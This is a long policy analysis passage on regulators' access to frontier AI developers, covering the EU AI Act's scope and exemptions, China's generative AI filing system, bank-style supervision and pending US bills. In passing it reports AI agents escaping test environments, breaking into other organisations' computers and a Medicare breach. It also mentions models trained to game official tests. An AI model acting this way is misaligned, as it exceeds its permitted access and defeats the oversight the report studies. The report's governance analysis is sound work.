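It is disputed whether the AI Office can use any of these powers on a model that a company keeps for itself. Lawyers told Constantin that the Act's research exemption covers testing. The same doubt applies to the proposed cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes those cases as raising questions about models that escape a test.

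Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before release, and Article 2(6) excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Recital 97 says that a company's own model does not count as being on the market if the company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

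*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, presents arguments for and against the view that the Act covers internal use. It identifies four ways to read Article 2(1), which defines the Act's scope, as covering such use. It then examines objections based on the Act's exemptions, especially the complex exemption for research.

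The Commission's case is strongest for a model that is already on sale. Its developer must assess risks from the model's development as well as its use, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was available in Europe at the time. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could reply that it meant the Hugging Face test to stay in a closed environment. That reply would be weaker for a test like the one in the Medicare case, where the task OpenAI gave an agent seems to have involved live websites.

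The case is much weaker for a model that a company never releases. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model for six months to write the training code for its next product. The Commission could argue that this work is essential to a product and that recital 97 therefore doesn't exclude the model. The developer would answer that the model was a research tool. The Act deals mainly with products, so a court might well agree with the developer.

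California's SB 53 avoids the problem by explicitly covering internal use. It requires much less information than a European request could, but no company can claim that internal use is outside the law. The EU would have to amend the AI Act to get the same certainty. Until it does, or a court decides the question, the office can reduce the uncertainty by tying its questions about internal safety to models that are on the market or due to be released.

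### Would companies stop writing down bad news?

Engineers who know that officials may read their test notes might write less, or let a lawyer soften what they wrote. The company would lose the honest record it needs to fix its own problems, and officials would get a complete but bland file. This objection is more serious for the European system than for a single questionnaire, because the company knows from the start that its file is for officials to read.

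American courts have considered a similar argument in other fields. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a judge refused to make a hospital hand over the minutes of meetings where doctors had reviewed a patient's care, reasoning that doctors would not criticise one another frankly if their remarks could end up in a lawsuit. The Supreme Court was less convinced in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). It made a university hand investigators the confidential reviews of a professor who alleged discrimination after being refused tenure. The Court accepted that some reviewers might become less candid, but said others might simply support their opinions with specific examples.

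Officials can make the problem worse by punishing frankness. In October Virkkunen said that a company that describes its own system as very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. That is a sensible rule for releases, but an engineer who heard it might avoid the word "dangerous" in the next report.

The objection applies much more to opinions than to facts. The technical file mostly requires facts, such as the number of operations and test results, and a company that leaves out a bad result risks a fine for supplying incomplete information. Computers also produce many of the most useful records automatically, such as those in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach. Requests for samples of these records give engineers little reason to soften their prose, though the company might decide to keep fewer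 of them. The Act could prevent this by setting a minimum retention period.

Fining a company for incomplete answers can't produce results from a test it never ran. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to test them but doesn't specify how many tests to run or how difficult they should be. External experts would have less reason than the developers to avoid bad news. Article 55 doesn't mention them, although Virkkunen has said that the Act obliges these companies to use them. The Code of Practice does mention them, but it allows exceptions, for instance when a company can't find a qualified evaluator.

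The Commission could also encourage companies to be frank by announcing that it will reduce or waive fines for problems they recorded promptly and fixed. Article 101 leaves room for this because it requires the Commission to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which an engineer could use to report that a bad test result is missing from the file.

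## China's filing system for algorithms and generative AI

Before a company in China can offer a chatbot to the public, it must send officials a file about the chatbot and let them test the model. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs this system with its provincial offices. In the EU, by contrast, a developer can keep its technical file until the AI Office asks for it.

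### The algorithm registry and the interim measures

The system began with recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what people see in a video feed or a list of search results. Since March 2022, some providers have had to enter these in a national registry within ten working days of starting a service. They report the type of algorithm, where they use it, their own assessment of its risks and the text they propose to publish. The duty applies to services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization", meaning they could influence what many people think or do. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) counted China's work among the earliest experiments in tools for regulating AI.

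In January 2023 the government extended the registry to software that generates text, images, voices or video. The law firm Han Kun (2023) explains that both the company offering the service and the supplier of the underlying technology must file. Chinese officials therefore hear directly from the supplier, unlike eSafety in its study of companion services.

China's main rules for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven central government bodies, including the police ministry, issued together in 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. An earlier draft would have required an assessment before any public launch, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final text is narrower, but the pseudonymous analyst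 Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, reports in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that officials generally apply the requirement to all public chatbots and image generators.

When officials inspect a provider, Article 19 also requires it to explain the sources and types of its training data, its rules for labelling the data and how its algorithms work. The labelling rules are useful because they show which answers the provider taught its model to give or avoid. The article does not require officials to suspect a breach before they inspect. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. If a provider breaks the measures, they can order it to correct the problem, and they can suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious.

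### One application, from the province to the national list

A company usually starts with the algorithm registry, which Bit Wise describes as largely a formality. A public chatbot then needs a second, much harder filing for its model. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry bureau, sets out these steps.

1. The company notifies the CAC's provincial office and gets a form.
2. It prepares the documents.
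3. It assesses its own model and sets up test accounts.
4. It gives the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is dissatisfied, the company revises the documents or changes the model and applies again. Otherwise the office passes the application to the CAC.
6. The CAC carries out its own review of the documents and the technology. It then issues a filing number or makes the company start again.

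The file describes the model's functions, algorithms and training data. It also includes the security assessment, the labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and the questions the company used to test the model. Officials receive one test account with the company's content filters on and another with them off.

The public sees very little of what companies submit. For the algorithm registry, a company publishes a short account of how its algorithm works and what it is for. For the model filing, the CAC publishes a list of the services that have passed, with their filing numbers.

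Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI features for phones, went through this process. Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed the filing on 8 July 2026 under the number Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057, according to the technology news site IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026). The number seems to contain a date, 16 June 2025. If Apple applied then, approval took almost 13 months, but the site does not explain the digits. The announcement shows that officials accepted the service, but not what they tested or whether Apple had to change anything.

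### What the standard tests

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, supports the filings. It has been in force since 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it, so companies that file models had a say in how models are assessed.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of "socialist core values", has eight, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism and pornography. The other four groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. A company must also reject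 any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy".

| Material the company prepares | Minimum size | Subjects it must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked keywords | 10,000, updated weekly | Core values and discrimination |
| Questions to test the model's answers | 2,000, updated monthly | All 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500, updated monthly | Core values and discrimination |
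| Questions the model must not refuse | 500, updated monthly | China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroes, as well as gender, age and health |

The last set requires the model to answer many questions about Chinese politics acceptably, so a company can't pass by making it refuse them all.

Politics makes up a smaller share of the written minimums for test questions than critics might expect. The standard assigns 1,130 of the 2,000 questions to particular risks, and 400 of these concern core values, a group that also includes pornography and terrorism. The company chooses the subjects of the other 870. But nobody outside the system knows what officials ask when they run their own tests. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed who had inside experience agreed that controlling content was the top priority.

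None of the 31 headings mentions biological weapons, hacking or loss of control, the main risks California's SB 53 addresses. "Endangering national security" might cover instructions for making a weapon. But questions that check whether a model's answers are acceptable are unlikely to reveal that an agent will break into other organisations' computers, as OpenAI's agent did.

The company's own results are weaker evidence than the officials' tests, because the standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, possibly on the same questions.

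### How many services have filed, and how long it takes

The latest official count is 1,245 services as of the end of October 2026, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Another 955 applications that rely on an already filed model had completed a simpler local registration, which does not require a security assessment report. A company can file several services, so these are not counts of companies or models.

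The earlier figures in the table come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Date | Services filed |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
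| March 2025 | 346 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 |

Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the city's average filing time to two months, partly by guiding companies individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). About 30% of the country's filed models come from Beijing, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Other provinces may be slower, and companies that have to adjust their models repeatedly can take longer than the average.

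The industry grew quickly while companies filed. A state research institute estimated that it was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, 40% more than the year before, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *中国生成式AI用户突破7亿人 普及率超过五成* (2026) reported that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by mid-2026. These figures are strong evidence that an industry can grow while regulators collect files before launch, though this one might have grown faster without filing. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may concentrate on business customers or launch abroad first while they wait.

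### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Under some of the newer rules, officials receive information after launch. In September 2025 the CAC issued a rule requiring most network operators to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial office within four hours of learning of it, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. New York will allow 72 hours. Under a separate guide for generative AI, providers should report at once if, for example, a large data leak or a serious breach of core socialist values affects more than 10,000 users.

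Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law in October added a clause that supports AI development and calls for attention to ethics and for risk monitoring.

In 2026 the CAC began to list services that run on phones instead of company servers. It announced seven in July, including Apple's, and three more in September from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, according to etnet's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026). Under the standard, such a phone must check answers against a keyword list, update that list when the phone goes online, and keep safety logs. Officials can therefore require new blocked words long after approving the model.

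Separate rules for AI services that imitate people took effect in July 2026. That month the CAC said it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products that broke its rules, and the government's planning agency called for faster work on a general AI law, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所.

### Models used only inside a company

Article 2 of the interim measures excludes companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer that never released a model to the public there might never have to file.

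This exclusion fits a system designed around what the public reads, but it means the system does not cover the internal use that SB 53 covers or the tests in which most of the known 2026 incidents occurred. It is also unclear whether China's filing requirement covers models sold to businesses. Bit Wise reports that, according to people in the industry, officials had sometimes required filings for products meant only for business customers.

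### A filing or a licence?

Scholars disagree about whether filing amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, writes that lawyers see many companies merely registering their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that officials treat registration like licensing, withholding acceptance until they are satisfied with a model's safety. Both may be right, but about different companies, because an application built on a filed model needs only the simpler registration.

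Sheehan's description fits new public models better, because a company that only had to notify officials would not need two months on average or have to change its model to get a filing number. Approval before release, which some proposals in the United States would also introduce, gives officials much more power than a right to read the file. They can delay a product without formally refusing it, and the company may find it hard to appeal without a refusal to challenge.

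The CAC does not publish failed applications. In May 2024 a Chinese news outlet estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had been filed successfully, but the others had not necessarily failed. Sixty came from academic institutions, which may never have meant to offer them to the public.

This secrecy also makes it impossible to tell whether the system improves safety. Filing leads companies to retrain some models after official tests, but outsiders can't see whether the changes prevented fraud, protected personal information or only removed criticism of the government. CSET, the American think tank that published the English translation of the standard, says it is unclear whether officials can enforce the stricter requirements when companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. In 2024, when the CAC had accepted fewer than 200 filings, one lawyer told Bit Wise that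 it was already struggling to keep up.

### Can routine access serve censorship?

China's interim measures on generative AI are officially meant to promote the technology's "healthy development" while protecting national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. They also call for "tolerant and cautious" regulation that gives equal weight to development and security. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to simplify filing and reduce its cost to companies.

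Some of the tests support these reasons. According to CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, the standard builds on a 2024 technical document that covers algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, which people outside China also recognise as risks. The standard also directs companies to look for backdoors, hidden flaws that let an attacker control a model. A file that helped officials find a backdoor would be valuable under any government.

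The same file also helps officials censor. Article 4 of the measures requires providers to uphold core socialist values, and officials can check compliance by reading the blocked keywords and questioning the unfiltered model. Critics of routine access can reasonably ask what would stop another government from using its testers in the same way, since an official with an account on an unreleased model can ask it about the president as well as about pathogens.

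The objection is strongest where one agency decides what a model may say, tests it and controls its launch, as the CAC does. It is much weaker against SB 53, which gives the office that receives the reports no power to block a release. American courts would probably also resist an open attempt to copy the Chinese content rules, as the Ninth Circuit's decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta* suggests.

Informal pressure is harder for a court to stop, because a company that wants a quick approval may change its model's answers without being ordered to. A law could reduce this danger by limiting official tests to named subjects, such as weapons and hacking, and by forbidding officials to ask for changes in how a model discusses lawful opinions. If testers also had to record every question they put to the model, a judge could check whether they had followed the law.

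## Bank supervision as a model for AI developers

Bank supervisors monitor the same firm all year and have access to its records and staff, without having to suspect it of wrongdoing. By comparison, officials in China examine a chatbot before its launch, and officials in California read a summary every three months. Some researchers want governments to supervise frontier AI developers the way they supervise banks. The bank failures of 2023 suggest that officials with this access can still fail to recognise a danger or act on it.

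### How officials learn about a bank

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. An examiner from the Comptroller's office may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. In 2014 the Fed had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important banking groups. The teams spent most of their time reading the banks' internal reports, some of which arrived daily. They also met regularly with managers to ask how the banks had reached particular decisions, and occasionally examined one subject in depth.

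Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, explains why banks need supervisors as well as rules. Nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, the way a regulator can measure a factory's pollution, so the rules rely on substitutes, mainly a minimum amount of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. A bank can meet the minimum and still take more risk than the rule's drafters intended. Under an early version of the rules, a promise to lend required no capital if it lasted a year or less, so banks made many promises that lasted just under a year, which supervisors could see but the public could not.

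Laws on frontier AI also rely on indirect measures of risk, such as the number of operations used in training. A developer could stay just below a threshold, or train a model to do well on the tests that officials use. An official who reads internal documents and talks to engineers has a better chance of noticing either tactic.

Supervisors rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5, usually once a year, on its capital, management and four other areas. They keep the ratings and most of their findings confidential. A bank can therefore admit a weakness without frightening its customers, but outsiders can't tell whether the supervisors are doing their job.

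Officials can respond to a problem in steps. The last column of the table suggests an equivalent for an AI developer.

| Step | What it means for a bank | Possible equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Written finding | The bank must fix a named problem | A letter asking the company to review its agents' logs more often |
| Low rating | Higher insurance premiums, and official approval for new directors | More frequent reports and tests |
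| Refusal of a request | No merger or new branch | No permission for a larger training run |
| Formal order | The bank must stop an unsafe practice | A ban on running certain agents with internet access |
| Personal or financial penalty | Fines, or the removal of managers | The same |
| Loss of licence or deposit insurance | Usually the end of the bank | No further training of frontier models |

Legal remedies short of closing a bank are fairly recent. Tarullo explains that under an 1863 law the Comptroller could close a bank that broke the rules but had no milder legal remedy. Closing a bank for a small breach would have hurt its borrowers, so officials often let the breach pass. Congress added formal orders in 1966 and fines in 1978. A law that let officials shut down an AI model but do nothing less drastic would give them a similar reason to overlook small breaches.

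### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further by stationing inspectors at the country's 54 nuclear power plants. Its rules have long required plant owners to give inspectors an office and the same access as regular employees, and have forbidden staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors on site can find problems that aren't in any report, such as a leaking pump.

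An AI developer has less for an inspector to see than a nuclear plant does. Most of the evidence is in files, which officials could read elsewhere, as British bank supervisors generally do, although the Comptroller's office places staff at large banks. Working on site would mainly help officials have informal conversations and read material too sensitive to leave the building. Nuclear inspectors also have accepted measures of danger, such as the estimated frequency of reactor core damage. No equivalent measure exists for frontier models, so AI inspectors would have to rely more on judgement.

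### The case for supervising frontier developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines supervision as the power to obtain private information outside an investigation, combined with discretion over how to respond. He proposes a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision.

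Developers would start by sending regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could then request more information, observe internal meetings and interview employees. At first they would mostly spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

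In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills sets three conditions for using supervision: no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve the aim. He believes frontier AI meets all three.

He objects to fixed rules because they go out of date quickly in a field that changes this fast, and because many of the most serious risks are still speculative. Supervisors can watch a risk without restricting anything until they know more. *From Principles to Rules* similarly recommends that governments begin with broad principles, watch closely how companies apply them, and write more detailed rules as they learn. It argues that officials can judge whether a company's safety practice is good enough more easily than they can design one. It concedes that more detailed rules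 might be better if, for example, companies could not cope with the uncertainty.

Audits have a different weakness. An auditor checks a company against a standard, usually at one point in time, and then leaves. Wills argues that officials who stay in touch with a company build up expertise and can learn of its models' new abilities and internal uses before the company announces them.

Supporters of continuous supervision add that a company can prepare for a scheduled examination, and that a dangerous event can begin and end between examinations. OpenAI's agents used the German wiki for about seven weeks, less than the three months between Californian summaries. A team assigned to OpenAI might have seen the activity in the company's logs if it had access to them and knew what to look for.

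Such teams are expensive, but few companies would need one. At the Fed's 2014 staffing level, teams for five developers would need 75 to 100 people. That is roughly double the 40 people who worked on AI safety at the EU's AI Office before enforcement began. The companies could pay for the teams through a levy, as regulated financial firms commonly do.

Wills's first condition is hard to establish today because governments have barely tried the alternatives, such as the European Commission's power to test models. If the alternatives work, a government may not need permanent teams. The counterargument is that teams take years to train, so a government that waits for the alternatives to fail will not have a trained team when it needs one.

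The bank model also assumes that someone has already decided how much risk is acceptable. In Tarullo's account, Congress and the agencies make that decision for banks, mainly by setting capital requirements, and supervisors make sure that banks do not undermine it. No American law specifies how safe a frontier model must be, so AI supervisors would have to decide this themselves, much as bank supervisors did in the 1960s. A legislature could reduce the problem by naming the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as the theft of a model or an agent's escape from a test, and leaving supervisors to judge developers' methods of preventing them.

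Banks also get more in return for being supervised. Federal insurance makes customers willing to deposit money with them, and they can borrow from the Fed when they run short of cash. A developer that accepted supervision under Wills's law would get only permission to continue work it can already do, so it would have more reason than a bank to fight the law in Congress and in court.

### Supervision by contract

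Anthropic cited bank supervision as a model when it promised to host embedded evaluators. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that Anthropic's plan leaves out the features that make bank supervision work. A bank cannot stop paying its supervisor after a disagreement. The supervisor can also move from a question to a warning to an order, and can finally forbid an action, whereas an evaluator who can only look and publish is closer to an auditor.

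The proposed alternative would give an independent team in each company the power to stop the developer from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting agents operate outside a closed environment. The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive. All participating developers would pay into a common fund managed by an independent body, so no company would pay its own supervisors. The team would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage.

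A contract could create all this without waiting for legislation. The paper's precedent is the New York clearing house, an association of banks. Before the United States had a central bank, the association examined its members when rumours spread, published its findings, and suspended or expelled banks that failed. Governments later took over the task by law.

The clearing house could discipline its members because expulsion would have damaged their business, but a developer that left an AI contract might lose little. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to deal only with supervised developers. They also propose that the power to stop training and releases take effect only once enough companies have signed, so that the first to join does not fall behind. They accept that a contract will not bind unwilling companies and that lasting supervision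 needs a law. An agreement between competitors to hold back products might also violate competition law.

The team would report to a private body, which is the larger gap for a government that wants information. Officials would learn more only if the contract let the team tell them what it had seen. The SAFE AI Act, a bill before the US Congress, provides for government evaluators instead. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

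An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes an arrangement partway between a contract and a government agency. FINRA, a private body, writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of a government agency. A similar body for AI might hire specialists faster than a government could, and officials could require it to share information, but its members would be the companies it regulated.

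### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and quadrupled in size within a few years. At the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and it had given up its hedges against such a rise. For most of its last year it had no chief risk officer. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March, according to Tarullo.

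The Fed supervised the bank and had access to all this information. In its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first but admitted that its supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action". It reported that they had issued 54 findings since 2019, and that 31 were still open at the end of 2022. Reuters' *Red flags galore* (2023) put the number of open warnings at three times the average for a bank of that size. The Fed had started work on an enforcement action in August 2022 but had not finished when the bank failed, according to *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*.

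The Federal Reserve also concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew. Tarullo finds that they concentrated on the bank's procedures for managing its cash needs and paid too little attention to whether it could meet those needs. In July 2022 the bank failed to meet a new requirement to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to last through 30 days of stress, and the supervisors took no action. When its internal models gave worrying results, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its business, and the supervisors still did not respond quickly.

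The bank's official capital figure did not show that it was in trouble, because the rules let it ignore losses on bonds that it planned to keep. It reported equity of $15 billion at the end of 2022, but at market prices the figure would have been about minus $3 billion.

Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervision had come to resemble management consulting. He argued that tougher supervision or more rules would not be enough, and that examiners should focus more on the main risks to a bank's finances. The institute has an interest in lighter rules, but Tarullo's account supports Newell's complaint that examiners focus too much on procedure.

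A supervisor at an AI company could make the same mistake, for example by confirming that OpenAI had a policy for monitoring its agents without checking whether anybody had searched the logs. Some of OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, according to a UN scientific panel that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. An official who saw the same traffic might also have missed its significance, but would have had no training deadline to meet and could have insisted on an explanation.

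### Credit Suisse

Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had also supervised Credit Suisse closely before the bank failed and UBS took it over in an emergency deal in March 2023. In a report that December, FINMA said it had carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank from 2018 to 2022. The reviews identified 382 points that needed action, and FINMA classed the risk as high or critical in 113 of them.

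FINMA had used many of its powers over the years but, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, never the strongest. It attributed part of the problem to gaps in the law and asked for the power to fine banks and for rules holding named managers responsible. The US Congress added some of these middle steps decades ago, but American supervisors still acted too late in 2023. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry in 2024 also criticised FINMA for relaxing the bank's capital requirements in 2017, so missing powers do not fully explain FINMA's weakness.

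Both cases may make supervision look worse than it is. Tarullo notes that the public hears about supervisors mainly when a bank fails, and almost never when they prevent a failure. Decisions that seemed reasonable at the time also look foolish once everyone knows the outcome. Most of the research he reviews suggests that supervision has made the banking system safer. But three of the 30 largest American banks failed within about two months in 2023, and he takes this as a sign that supervision is not effective enough against serious weaknesses in banks that comply with the rules.

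### Making officials act

Some laws try to prevent delay by requiring supervisors to act when a bank crosses a fixed threshold. After hundreds of American savings institutions failed in the 1980s, Congress required supervisors to take certain measures as a bank's capital falls. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital did not fall low enough to trigger these measures in time. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, has since examined triggers based on unsafe practices instead of capital.

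An AI law could require the supervisor to respond to certain events. If an agent left its test environment, for example, the supervisor would have a week to either restrict similar tests or explain in writing why it had not. The supervisor could still use its judgement, since some escapes are trivial, but someone would have to sign any decision not to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, and someone else to review them.

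Companies would try to avoid any trigger with serious consequences, for example by describing an escape as planned behaviour. Supervisors with access to the logs could check such a claim, which is an advantage over relying on incident reports alone, but they would need time and skill. Tarullo describes how far bank supervision has fallen behind in this respect. Between 1999 and 2024 the assets of the five largest American banking groups more than tripled after inflation, while the Fed's supervisory staff grew by only about half between 2001 and 2022. In October 2025 the Fed announced that it would cut that staff by 30%.

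### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when officials serve the companies they oversee instead of the public. An official may treat a company leniently in the hope of a well-paid job there. Officials who spend every day with a company's staff may also come to share their outlook, even without any hope of personal gain. Continuous supervision increases both dangers because the officials have close contact with one firm and wide discretion over how to treat it. AI developers can also offer far higher salaries than a government.

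Bank and nuclear regulators have developed several remedies:

- moving supervisors to another firm at least every five years;
- making them wait several years before they can work for a company they have supervised;
- examining the same subject at several firms at once;
- giving two agencies overlapping responsibility;
- asking outsiders to review the supervisors' work;
- appointing someone to argue against the team's conclusions;
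- moving work away from the firm's offices.

Not all of these would suit AI. With only about five frontier developers, an official who moved from one to another would arrive at a competitor's offices knowing the first developer's secrets. A long waiting period would discourage the specialists the government most needs, since the developers are their most likely future employers. Joint examinations are more promising. Outsiders have already studied several developers at once, in METR's review of internal use at four companies and the British Institute's comparison of safeguards. An official who has read four companies' monitoring reports is also harder to convince that a fifth company's poor results are normal.

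Political pressure can have the same effect as capture. Tarullo points out that in good times almost nobody campaigns for strict bank supervision, because borrowers want loans and insured depositors feel safe. In 2006 the agencies proposed guidance to restrain commercial property lending, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the next few years, many after heavy losses on these loans. An AI supervisor would face similar complaints from customers, investors and parts of the government whenever it wanted to delay a useful model.

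The US banking agencies have some protection from political pressure because they do not depend on Congress for their annual budgets, so legislators cannot cut their funding to punish an unpopular decision. But Tarullo warns that growing presidential control over the agencies could expose supervisors to White House pressure, and an AI supervisor would face the same risk.

### Discretion without accountability

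Supervisors can be too harsh as well as too lenient, and secrecy hides both problems. Most of what they tell a bank is not legally binding, but the bank usually complies because it may later need their approval for a merger, and few banks want a public quarrel with the agency that rates them. Critics accused American supervisors of using the vague idea of "reputation risk" to push banks into dropping lawful customers, such as cryptocurrency firms. In 2025 the Comptroller's office and the Fed stopped including reputation risk in their examinations.

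A government could misuse AI supervision in the same way. An official who disliked a model's political answers might delay its release by raising many doubts about the company's security, without ever mentioning the answers. Because the findings would be confidential, the public would see only the delay. Wills acknowledges that supervisors may act arbitrarily and companies may not know in advance how to comply.

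Tarullo would limit bank supervisors to protecting the purpose of existing rules. He would not let them quietly raise requirements or steer banks away from lawful business that does not threaten the banks' safety. An AI law could limit supervisors to named risks, as it could official testers. It could also require supervisors to give written reasons for any demand that delays a release, and let the company appeal to someone outside the supervisory team. In an emergency, supervisors could impose a short pause that would end unless an independent body extended it, as Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest.

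Since 1991, Congress has also required an independent inspector to investigate how a failed bank was supervised if the failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, the Fed published many of its confidential letters to the bank. Under a similar rule for AI, any serious incident would lead to a public review of the supervisor's conduct, with the technical details removed. The reviewer would need access to the confidential file, because neither the company nor the supervisor has much reason to disclose its own mistakes.

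### The regulator as a target

A supervisor that collects confidential information also becomes a target for hackers. In February 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency disclosed that someone had gained access to its email system through an administrator's account. In April it classified the breach as a major incident and told Congress that the emails contained highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had been reading about 100 officials' email since mid-2023 and had access to some 150,000 messages. The banks JPMorgan Chase and BNY then sent the agency less information electronically.

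The case gives AI developers a serious argument against sharing their secrets. The Comptroller's office examines how well banks protect their computers, yet intruders had access to its email for more than a year before it noticed. A new AI regulator would have less experience and might face more capable attackers, including foreign intelligence services. The banks' reaction also shows that a breach can reduce a regulator's access to information even when it has a legal right to it.

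Supervisors can keep model weights and the most sensitive documents out of their own systems by working on the developer's computers at its offices. This would not have protected the Comptroller's office, because the intruders read officials' emails to one another. An AI supervisor's notes might explain exactly which behaviour a company's monitoring fails to catch, so officials would have to keep them on computers with no connection to ordinary email, share them only with the few people who need them and delete them when they are no longer useful.

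The government could also require background checks and security clearances. These reduce the risk that an official will steal or sell secrets but do not stop an outside hacker. They take time and could exclude many of the foreign researchers who work in AI. A sensible rule would require the strictest clearance for people who work with weights or security plans, and a lighter check for those who read summaries.

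Having officials work at the company's offices protects its documents but makes capture more likely, and a standard remedy for capture is to move officials out. The company might also see which files they open and guess what worries them. One compromise is a locked room at the company that only the agency can enter, with computers that the agency controls. Officials would read and discuss the sensitive files there and do the rest of their work in a government building.

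## Bills before the US Congress

Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier AI, but five proposals would give federal officials information about models without a formal investigation.

- The FRONTIER Act would combine reports to the Commerce Department with checks by private organisations. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it.
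- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.
- The American AI Security Act, by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release.
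- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would let the Energy Department demand a model's code, data and weights.

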